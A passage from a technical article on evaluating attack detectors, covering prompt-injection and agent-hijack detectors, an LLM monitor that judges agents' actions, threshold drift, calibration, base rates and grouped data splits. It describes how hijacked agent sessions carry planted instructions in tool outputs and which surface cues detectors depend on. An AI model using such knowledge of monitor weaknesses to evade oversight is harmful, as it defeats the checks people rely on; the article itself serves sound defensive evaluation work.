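| Monitor (no training) | 0.856 | 0.83–0.93 | 0.930 | – |

No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. The same methods did well on AgentDojo after training on its other tasks (last column), so these failures can't be because AgentDojo is too hard.

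The word model scored almost perfectly on new AgentDrift domains, so a team that held out domains would have concluded that it would also work on new attacks. But one language model wrote all five domains, and each category of session has its own template. For example, the string "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions and 5% of the hijacked ones. Deleting all the digits hardly affected the score, because many other words also identify the template. In AgentDojo, five stock phrases occur in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones, so a rule that looked only for those phrases would have an AUROC of 0.998. Attackers can also influence some of the cues that detectors rely on.

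Scores on the held-out domains were therefore a sound estimate of performance on new domains from the same generator, but gave no information about performance on a new source. The losses here, from 26 to 48 points, are much larger than the 8 to 17 points Fomin measured by holding out one dataset of prompts at a time. Fomin's probe was still trained on many other datasets, while these detectors were trained on only one.

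Even within AgentDojo, scores depended on how the data was grouped. When no user task appeared in both training and test data, the three detectors that don't read the text scored between 0.741 and 0.840. When no attacker goal appeared in both, they scored between 0.645 and 0.719. The second set of scores is more relevant to a team worried about new attacker goals.

The monitor's AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It judges only whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, and never reads the tools' outputs, which contain the planted text and its stock phrases. That task is the same on any benchmark, which may be why the monitor transferred. However, Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with those results in mind, so 0.93 could be too high.

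It isn't clear which difference between the benchmarks made the trained detectors fail, because the tools, the tasks, the attacks, the models that produced the sessions and the definition of a hijack all changed at once. In AgentDojo, a hijack requires the attacker to have reached their goal. The test also went in only one direction, from AgentDrift to AgentDojo.

### Good rankings and bad thresholds

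A threshold chosen on old data can fail even when the ranking holds up, as happened with Friday's traffic in CIC-IDS2017.

Abbasi and colleagues set each threshold at the score that 80% of the training attacks exceeded. For the embedding model, this gave a false-positive rate of 0.1% on familiar domains. In held-out domains its AUROC stayed above 0.90, but the threshold worked poorly in several of them. The false-positive rate rose to 4.6% in medicine, 4.9% in coding and 10.6% on the web, while recall fell to 62% in email and 35% in banking. The combined model's false-positive rate was between 50% and 72% in every held-out domain.

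Teams can try to correct a threshold without labels by choosing the one that gives the usual number of alerts on new traffic. This controls the number of alerts but doesn't improve the model's ranking of sessions. With 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain, the method cut the combined model's false-positive rate to between 22% and 31%. But when the researchers assumed that 2% of sessions were attacks, the sequence model's recall fell to between 12% and 27%.

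*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) has a clear example of each kind of failure. Biswas set the thresholds of three released prompt-injection detectors so that each flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in the deepset collection, then tested them at those thresholds on other data, including 150 instructions planted in emails and tables to change what the model does with them. A fourth detector was an ordinary language model asked whether its input contained an injection.

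| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless documents flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.7% | 39.7% | 0.424 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 30.7% | 14.5% | 0.625 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (smaller version) | 3.3% | 2.7% | 0.585 |
| Language model as judge | 19.5% | 0.1% | 0.909 |

ProtectAI's detector flagged a larger share of the harmless documents than of the attacks, and no threshold would make it useful on this data. The judge ranked attacks well above harmless documents but missed 80.5% of the attacks, because its threshold was too high for the new documents. It raised about a tenth as many false alarms as the team had allowed. A lower threshold would catch some of the missed attacks.

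A detector's threshold can also produce more false positives than intended when the harmless traffic changes. *Beyond AUROC* tested five detectors on four chat models. Four are jailbreak detectors that examine the model's internal signals, and the fifth is a simpler one that measures how unusual the text is. The researchers set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions. The main detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' prompts. On a second collection of real conversations, the false-positive rate was above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model.

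Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% but cut MTK's average recall on Llama 2 across twelve jailbreak families from 96.5% to 57.0%. The higher figure depended on a threshold that flagged too many real prompts.

The average also hides large differences between attack families. On Llama 3, the detector had an AUROC of 0.918 for the SAA family but caught 0.2% of its attacks. On Llama 2, it caught 11.4% of SAA attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Attacks in the same family can have almost the same score, so a small change in the threshold can catch or miss nearly all of them. At a 1% budget, none of the detectors that use internal signals averaged more than 41.6% recall, although their average AUROCs reached 0.962.

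### Is a score of 0.8 an 80% chance?

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often inputs are actually attacks, so about 80% of the inputs it scores at 0.8 are attacks. To measure miscalibration, researchers usually sort inputs into bins by score, find the gap between the average score and the actual share of attacks in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of inputs in it.

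When attacks are rare, missing them barely affects this measure. Biswas tested the larger Prompt Guard 2 on 60 planted scams and pieces of misinformation among 778 harmless documents, and got a seemingly good error of 0.062. On the attacks alone, the error was 0.907, so the average attack scored about 0.09. Because attacks made up only 7% of the inputs, they would have added only about 0.07 to the overall error even if the detector had scored every one at 0.

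The same detector caught 78% of these attacks because its threshold was 0.004. A badly calibrated detector can still work if its threshold suits the data, so poor calibration mostly hurts people who read the score as a probability.

Biswas also reports that the detectors were almost certain that the attacks they missed were harmless, because one minus the score averaged at least 0.99 for these attacks. For the three released detectors, this follows largely from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so one minus its score is always above 0.97.

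### When attacks are rare

Even a detector whose ranking and threshold both hold up can produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven published evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. In practice, attacks or anomalies would probably be a small share of an organisation's sessions.

The effect on precision follows from counting alerts. Suppose a share π of N sessions are attacks. The detector raises π × N × recall true alerts and (1 − π) × N × FPR false ones, where FPR is the false-positive rate. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

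precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

The combined model had an AUROC of 0.879 on familiar tools, with a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192. At a 2% attack rate, its precision is (0.02 × 0.771) / (0.02 × 0.771 + 0.98 × 0.192) = 0.076. The same two rates give these results for other shares of attacks:

| Share of sessions that are attacks | Precision | False alerts per true alert |
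|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 31% | 2.2 |
| 2% | 7.6% | 12.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 249 |

A test set that is half attacks would therefore make this detector look usable. AUROC doesn't reveal the problem, because it measures how often a random attack scores higher than a random harmless case, which doesn't depend on how common attacks are. For half the alerts to be real at a 2% attack rate, recall would have to be 49 times the false-positive rate. With this model's recall, the false-positive rate would have to be 1.6%, about a twelfth of its actual value.

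Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the detector is run on. The combined model flagged 11.8% of the ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. A published precision is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless sessions used to measure it.

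Precision on new attacks falls further when attacks are rare. In the held-out domains, the combined model flagged at least half of the harmless sessions, so its precision at a 2% attack rate could not exceed 4% even if it caught every attack. The monitor also has low precision at this attack rate, although it ranks sessions well. With Llama 3.3 and its standard decision rule, it caught 90.0% of AgentDojo's hijacked sessions and flagged 17.3% of the harmless ones, which gives a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision was 32.0% on AgentDojo but 5.4% on AgentDrift.

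### Do scores on known and new attacks rise together?

Inflated scores would matter less if they still ranked detectors correctly. A team could then compare detectors on a random split and choose the best, knowing that it would perform worse on new attacks.

Researchers disagree about how often accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new kinds of data, and Abbasi and colleagues cite both positions. Miller and colleagues (2021) found that models' accuracy on out-of-distribution data often rises almost linearly with their accuracy on familiar data. Teney and colleagues (2023) showed that the relationship can also be inverted, so that choosing the model with the best score on familiar data means choosing a less robust one.

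*Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes how people use the straight-line pattern, known as accuracy on the line. They plot many models' scores on familiar data against their scores on out-of-distribution data, fit a line, and check how closely the models follow it. If the fit is good, a new model's score on familiar data predicts its out-of-distribution score. But fitting the line requires test results on the new data, which nobody has for attacks that have not happened. A team building an attack detector would have to assume that a line fitted to one kind of new attack also holds for the next.

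The relationship can also change direction as accuracy rises. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested how well image classifiers could be used to spot images unlike their training data, which is a different task from detecting attacks. Among classifiers with an accuracy of up to about 76%, the more accurate ones tended to be better at it (rank correlation 0.38). Above that, the more accurate ones tended to be very slightly worse (−0.08).

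The agent experiments give mixed evidence. The word and embedding models were best on familiar data and stayed best on the held-out AgentDrift domains, but the order of the three detectors that don't read the text reversed. On AgentDojo, all five trained detectors were close to chance, so there was no order to predict.

Detectors' ranking seems to hold on new data when the better detector's advantage comes from features that mean the same thing there. In a new AgentDrift domain, the templates the word model relied on still appeared, but the tool names the sequence model relied on did not. This explanation was formed after seeing the results, and it is useful only to a team that knows which features its detector relies on and which of them will change.

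A random split can also fail to rank detectors simply because they all do too well, as Zaro's four network detectors did.

### What helps with unseen variants

Adding examples of an attack that a detector misses can help it catch that attack but make it miss more of the others. MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with a bank of harmless and malicious examples. *Beyond AUROC* replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples with prompts in the style of the SAA family. On Llama 3, recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, another chat model, recall fell both on SAA (from 43.8% to 32.4%) and on the other families (from 47.2% to 9.5%). Replacing the same examples with ordinary malicious prompts had much smaller effects.

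The alternative is to give the detector better features. The monitor's success on AgentDojo suggests this approach, as does Zhang and colleagues' detector, which uses an attack's effect on the model instead of its wording. *KnowML* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to network traffic by deriving features from what attack tools can do.

The researchers collected 7,853 public code repositories for three attack families: two kinds of denial of service and password guessing over SSH, a protocol for remote logins. A language model read each repository's documentation and listed the options a user can set. The researchers grouped options with the same meaning, and linked options that appear in the same tool or in a chain of related tools. Experts then turned the options and combinations into 214 traffic measurements. For example, an option that sets the packet size became a measurement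 of packet size. Where options suggested an attack from many machines, the system adds up the traffic reaching the target, because each connection can look harmless by itself.

Guo and colleagues compared their features with three existing sets on 21 attack variants, using three kinds of anomaly detector. The detectors trained only on harmless traffic and had to keep false positives at or below about 0.1%. F1 ranged from 0.75 to 1.00 with the new features and was often zero with the existing ones.

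More training can't help a detector find an attack if its features leave out what identifies that attack. One denial-of-service variant depends on a single field in the packet header. Two of the three existing feature sets don't measure that field, and every detector using them had an F1 of 0. Detectors using the third set, which does measure it, scored between 0.78 and 0.87, close to the 0.88 to 0.93 of those using the new features. More elaborate learning methods did not make up for missing features either. One method built to recognise new attacks scored between 0.80 and 0.97 on three variants, but flagged 20.7% of harmless traffic.

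These scores are weaker evidence about new attacks than they appear to be. Seven of the 21 variants came from two public attack tools, run with different settings. Guo and colleagues do not report excluding those tools' repositories from the collection they used to build the features. If the tools were in it, the features were partly designed around the test attacks, even though the detectors trained on no attacks. Rebuilding the features without those repositories and rerunning the test would show whether this affected the scores.

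The researchers simulated four more variants by changing particular properties of recorded harmless traffic. The changes were large and affected the properties that the new features measure. The researchers also chose each detector's settings to maximise recall, which can only be measured on attack data, and then used the same settings on the variants.

Performance also depended on the choice of model, even with the changed features. On password guessing in CIC-IDS2017, F1 was 0.96 with one kind of anomaly detector but 0.45 and 0.22 with the other two.

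Guo and colleagues claim only that their features help with variants that extend or recombine known methods, not with entirely new vulnerabilities. Their system leaves out attacks visible only in the contents of a message, such as SQL injection, so it would not help with the shop and forum attacks in the running example. They propose adding new methods to the collection as they appear, but someone first has to publish an implementation of the attack, and an expert may then have to design a measurement for it.

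## How should the data be split and the result reported?

Before splitting the data, a team should write down the claim its score must support, including what "new" means. In the running example, the claim might be that the detector catches attacks that use unfamiliar tools on unfamiliar vulnerabilities, while flagging about 1% of requests from unfamiliar visitors. No vulnerability, tool or visitor can then appear in both the training and test data. A team that expects attackers to reuse familiar tools can drop the unfamiliar-tools condition, and its score will probably be higher.

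The team then labels each attack record with its vulnerability, campaign, tool and source (the dataset, network or machine it came from), where known. A record made by altering another also needs a pointer to the original, because a later search may not find the connection. In *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026), the dataset included altered copies of real posts. Under a random split, a search for overlapping wording flagged 29% of the test posts. It found close copies but missed looser paraphrases, which only the record of each post's origin could reveal. The researchers then tested on original posts alone.

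### From links to groups

The team links any two attack records that share a vulnerability, campaign or tool named in the claim, and any two that are near-copies. If record A links to B and B links to C, all three belong to one group, even if A and C share nothing. These groups are the connected components of a graph, and the standard union-find algorithm computes them quickly. Larson and Leach built their groups of near-identical malware images this way. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026), which tests plagiarism detectors on pairs of documents, links pairs that share a document. Its code also checks that no group appears in both training and test data, which takes a few lines and catches many mistakes.

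However, *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) points out that one wrong link can affect a whole chain, because it joins everything on either side of it. A sensible precaution is to add one kind of link at a time and check the size of the largest group after each. If linking by tool raises the largest group from 20% of the attacks to 95%, the tool is probably as common as Nmap, and the team should drop that kind of link.

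*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of pictures of discarded computer hardware, avoids chains by attaching each picture to a central one that it closely resembles. This keeps groups compact, but two near-copies can attach to different centres and end up on opposite sides of the split. The benchmark also gives a useful check on any split, the leakage rate:

L = test records whose group has a record in training / all test records

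This rate is the share s in the earlier formula for mixed scores. On the hardware pictures, it is 0.75 under a random split and 0 under the grouped one. It counts only the shared causes that the team labelled, so a rate of zero doesn't rule out others.

The team groups harmless records by visitor or session for web traffic and by host for network traffic. If an attacker browsed the shop before attacking it, those harmless requests belong in the attack's group.

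### A worked example

Suppose the team adds 1,250 attack requests for a fifth vulnerability, in a webmail program. The dataset now has 6,250 attack requests and the same 250,000 harmless ones. One exploit script produced requests against both the shop system and the forum program. One webmail request is a near-copy of a forum request because the two programs include the same search component.

The shop, forum and webmail attacks therefore form a single group, although no webmail request resembles any shop request. The attacks on the file-transfer server form a second group, and those on the web framework form a third. That allows three folds, with one attack group in each. The harmless requests are split by visitor among the same three folds, so each test fold has about 83,000 of them. The recall figures below are invented.

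| Fold | Attacks held out | Attack requests tested | Attack requests in training | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shop, forum and webmail | 3,750 | 2,500 | 60% |
| 2 | File-transfer server | 1,250 | 5,000 | 20% |
| 3 | Web framework | 1,250 | 5,000 | 40% |

Splitting by CVE ID alone would have given five folds, and a detector trained on the shop script would have been tested on the same script in the forum fold.

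Pooled recall, computed over all the attack requests, is 48%, while the average recall of the three folds is 40%. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, recommend reporting both averages when groups differ in size, because the largest group dominates the pooled figure. If a random three-fold split gave a pooled recall of 95%, the inflation would be 47 points.

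Scikit-learn has ready-made functions, or splitters, for most of this:

| Splitter | What it does | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| `StratifiedGroupKFold` | Keeps groups whole and tries to balance the classes | The usual choice |
| `GroupKFold` | Keeps groups whole and, by default, evens out the number of records | Groups with a similar mix of classes |
| `LeaveOneGroupOut` | Holds out each group in turn | A handful of attack groups |
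| `GroupShuffleSplit` | Repeatedly draws a random set of whole groups | Too many groups to hold out each one |
| `StratifiedKFold` | Ignores groups and balances the classes | The random split, for comparison |

Scikit-learn's best-known splitting function, `train_test_split`, cannot take groups into account, according to the library's guide. `StratifiedGroupKFold`, which also tries to balance the classes across folds, requires at least as many groups as folds, according to its scikit-learn page. But every visitor counts as a group, so a request for five folds here would run without an error and leave two of them with no attacks. `LeaveOneGroupOut` would hold out thousands of visitors one by one. Splitting the attacks and the harmless records separately, then combining the folds, avoids both problems.

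The whole procedure looks like this:

```
links   = attack records with the same vulnerability, campaign or tool
links  += attack records that are near-copies
groups  = connected components of links, plus one group per visitor

for train, test in StratifiedGroupKFold(n_splits=3).split(X, y, groups):
    check that train and test have no group in common
    inner     = grouped folds made from train only
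    settings  = candidate with the best recall at 1% false positives on inner
    threshold = score that 1% of the harmless records in inner exceed
    detector  = preprocessing and model, fitted on train with settings
    save the detector's alerts on test

run the loop again with StratifiedKFold for both outer and inner folds
inflation = recall with random folds - recall with grouped folds
```

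The second run gives the score that the usual method would have produced. Its inner folds may lead to different settings, so to isolate the effect of the test split, a team can reuse the settings from the grouped run.

### Keeping the test data out of every fitting step

A grouped split prevents leakage only in the steps that keep the groups separate. Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An (2026), in *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*, measured the effect of a single careless step. They studied traffic from Cobalt Strike, a security-testing program that attackers also use to control machines they have broken into. They divided 17,577 encrypted connections from 62 recordings into five folds, keeping each recording within one fold.

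One preprocessing step replaced each fingerprint, a summary of how a program or server sets up encryption, with how often it occurred. Counting over the whole dataset instead of only the training folds raised F1 by 0.28 for the detector that used only encryption features. The step used no labels, but some fingerprints occur almost only in attack traffic, and a server absent from training should have received a count of zero. The full count gave the detector information about the test recordings that it could not have had in use.

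The same rule applies to scaling, filling in missing values, selecting features and creating extra examples of rare classes. Scikit-learn's `Pipeline` bundles such steps with the model so that the library refits them in every fold. Extra examples belong only in the training data, because the test folds should keep their natural mix of classes.

Choosing settings requires nested cross-validation, an inner round of cross-validation within each training set. The inner folds must also keep groups whole, as Baygin and colleagues warn. Otherwise the detector may be badly tuned, even if the final score measures its performance accurately.

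With K_o outer folds, K_i inner folds and Λ candidate settings, nested cross-validation fits K_o × (K_i × Λ + 1) models. The worked example has three outer folds, and each training set contains two attack groups, so two inner folds are possible. With 20 candidate settings, that would be 3 × (2 × 20 + 1) = 123 fits. This takes little compute, but each inner model would train on a single attack group, which is a poor basis for choosing anything. With so few groups, it may be better to fix the settings in advance and use the inner round only for the threshold.

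Skipping the inner round doesn't always matter, but it takes a rerun to find out. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues originally chose the maximum depth of their decision trees using the same folds that supplied the published scores. When they reran the study with nested cross-validation, their two main random forests did not change.

### Groups that don't divide neatly

A single group can dominate a fold. In the Cobalt Strike data, one recording supplied 1,626 connections, 45% of its fold, and none of them had an attack label. The best single-view detector's precision was 48% in that fold and at least 86% in the other four. Splitting the recording across folds would have evened out the results but reintroduced the leak. It is better to keep such a group whole and report its result separately. If one attack group dominates the training data, the team can limit how many of its records each model trains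 on. If one group contains nearly every attack in the dataset, no split can support a claim about new attacks.

Some classes have only one group, such as the botnet class in CIC-IDS2017, which comes from a single campaign. If the team holds that campaign out, the detector can't learn to label traffic as botnet. If the campaign stays in training, the test contains no botnet traffic. The team can still hold it out and measure whether the detector flags the traffic as some kind of attack, and should report the result as performance on a new attack type. Training on the early part of the campaign and testing on the late part gives a seen-cause score, which should be labeled separately.

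When campaign labels are missing, the team can use days as a substitute, as Campos did, or treat traffic between the same two machines as one campaign until there is a long enough pause. Either rule is a guess, so the team should try several rules and report how much the score changes.

When the data doesn't record which tool produced each example, similarity may be the only evidence that two examples share one. *PhreshPhish* (2025) is a dataset of phishing pages, many of which scammers build from ready-made kits, but it rarely records which kit produced a page. *PhreshPhish* drops test pages that are too similar to any training page. This removes the leak, but it may also remove the most common kits from the test and leave the unusual pages. Dropping the similar pages from training instead would keep the test representative but leave less training data.

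Some groups contain only one class. Of the 62 Cobalt Strike recordings, 20 contain no encrypted connection to a known attack server, so every connection in them counts as harmless. Recall and AUROC are undefined for these recordings, and averaging F1 over all 62 would require an arbitrary rule for them. It is simpler to measure recall on the groups that contain attacks and false positives on the groups that contain harmless records.

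If a group contains only one class, its labels are also worth checking. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues traced the 20 recordings to gaps in the published lists of attack servers. A connection to an unlisted attack server would have been labelled harmless, so some of the apparent false alarms could be real attacks.

### How many attacks did the test really contain?

A thousand test requests sounds like a lot, but if they come from 20 vulnerabilities, they may contain little more information than 20 requests. If the detector catches one request against a flaw, it will probably catch the next. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if outcomes for the same vulnerability are no more alike than outcomes for different ones, and 1 if the detector always catches either all of a vulnerability's requests or none. With m records per group, the design effect is the factor by which the grouping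 increases the variance of the score:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 50 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so 1,000 requests are equivalent to about 1,000 / 25.5 ≈ 39 independent ones. If measured recall is 80%, the usual 95% margin of error is 12.5 points for 39 independent requests, compared with 2.5 points for 1,000.

In the Cobalt Strike data, attacks make up 55.1% of the connections, so the classes look balanced. But the labels depend on the server at the other end, and several features describe all the traffic between two machines. Counting each combination of source, destination, port and recording once leaves 2,132 units. About 90 of these (4.2%) are attacks, and they account for all 9,688 attack connections. Islam and Shihavuddin make the same adjustment for the power-grid data, where a claim about new recordings rests on 15 files, not 78,368 rows.

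The *cluster bootstrap* turns this into an interval without an estimate of ρ. For 20 held-out vulnerabilities, it works as follows:

1. Draw 20 vulnerabilities at random from the 20, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the held-out results for each vulnerability drawn, and compute recall.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalls.

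Suppose the detector is tested on 50 requests for each of 20 vulnerabilities, and it catches every request for 16 of them and none for the other four. Recall is 80%, and the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole vulnerabilities, gives an interval of 60% to 95%. Resampling individual requests would give about 77.5% to 82.5%, which is far too narrow for a claim about new vulnerabilities. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues used the cluster bootstrap in their evasion tests, resampling whole recordings 2,000 times.

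If the detector catches everything, the cluster bootstrap gives an interval with no width, because every resample has a recall of 100%. The team can use an exact calculation instead, counting each vulnerability as caught or missed by a rule chosen beforehand, such as an alert on at least half its requests. If the true miss rate is x, the chance of catching 20 out of 20 is (1 − x)^20, which falls to 5% when x = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139. A perfect result on 20 held-out vulnerabilities is therefore consistent with a miss rate of up to 13.9%, at one-sided 95% confidence. Treating the 1,000 requests as independent would put the limit at 0.3%.

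To bring the limit below 5%, the detector would have to catch 59 vulnerabilities out of 59. A perfect result on the three groups in the worked example would leave the limit at 63%. Both limits assume that the held-out vulnerabilities resemble a random sample of future ones, which nobody can check in advance.

The spread of scores across folds can't replace such an interval, because the folds share much of their training data. Five folds are also too few for some common significance tests. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues note that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can't give a p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs of scores, however large the difference between two detectors.

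With few groups, each group's result is more informative than any interval. A published summary of the worked example might read: "At a threshold set for 1% false positives, the detector caught 48% of attack requests from unseen vulnerabilities and tools (60%, 20% and 40% in the three groups), compared with 95% under a random split." It should also include the measured false-positive rate on new visitors, the rules for linking records, and the number and sizes of the groups. A trivial baseline helps put the score in context. The best Cobalt Strike detector had an F1 of 0.88, but calling every connection an attack gave 0.71. Anyone planning to use the detector will also need its precision at a realistic attack rate.

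### Grouping prompts by their origin

The September 2026 benchmark PIDS-Bench applies several of these rules to prompt injection. Shire and Kim used GPT-4o-mini to write variations of existing prompts, or seeds. They divided the 35,000 prompts into 27,093 for training, 3,989 for validation and 3,918 for testing, keeping all versions of a seed in the same split. For the detectors they trained, they chose thresholds using only the validation prompts.

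They also froze the split by publishing a checksum for the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Later teams can check that they have the same test, and nobody can move an awkward prompt unnoticed after seeing the results.

Grouping by seed doesn't remove the style of the model that wrote the variations. The best detector had an F1 of 0.997 on the test prompts that GPT-4o-mini wrote from templates and 0.983 on the rest. Shire and Kim therefore treat recall on the two attack types that rely most on generated text as an upper limit.

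Their intervals come from resampling individual prompts, which makes them too narrow for claims about new sources. The same detector's false-positive rate on the 872 harmless security prompts from public collections was 31.4%, with an interval of 28.8% to 34.2%. The results for each collection vary much more:

| Collection | Harmless prompts | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 664 | 37.0% |
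| OpenAssistant | 140 | 18.3% |
| Dolly | 68 | 4.7% |

If each collection had equal weight, the false-positive rate would be 20%. The 31.4% rate mostly reflects LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the interval provides little information about the rate on a fourth collection.

### Grouping vulnerabilities by CVE ID

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a published vulnerability in the next 30 days, which helps organisations decide what to patch first. It isn't an attack detector, but it has the same problem with repeated records. One vulnerability can supply many rows of training data because facts about it, such as whether exploit code is public, change over time.

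In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) split the data for the third version of the system into five folds by CVE ID, so that all the rows for one vulnerability stayed together. They kept the share of exploited vulnerabilities the same in each fold, which matters because attackers had exploited only 6.4% of the 192,035 vulnerabilities in the data.

They also split by date. The training data ended on 31 October 2021, and the test used what was known about each vulnerability on 1 December to predict exploitation over the next 30 days. Without the month between them, the outcomes of the last training rows could overlap with the test period.

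Grouping by CVE ID can still leave related vulnerabilities, such as two flaws in one product, in both the training and test sets. More than 1,000 of the model's 1,477 features identify the vendor, so it can learn that attackers favour certain companies' products. The model can legitimately use this to predict attacks on a known vendor's next flaw, but these folds don't measure how well it would do on a vendor absent from its training data.

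EPSS's headline result, an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.78, comes from a later test that split the data only by date. Most of the vulnerabilities in that test were probably in the training data as well. A date-only split suits a system that keeps rescoring every published vulnerability, but the 0.78 doesn't measure how well EPSS predicts attacks on vulnerabilities published after its training ended.
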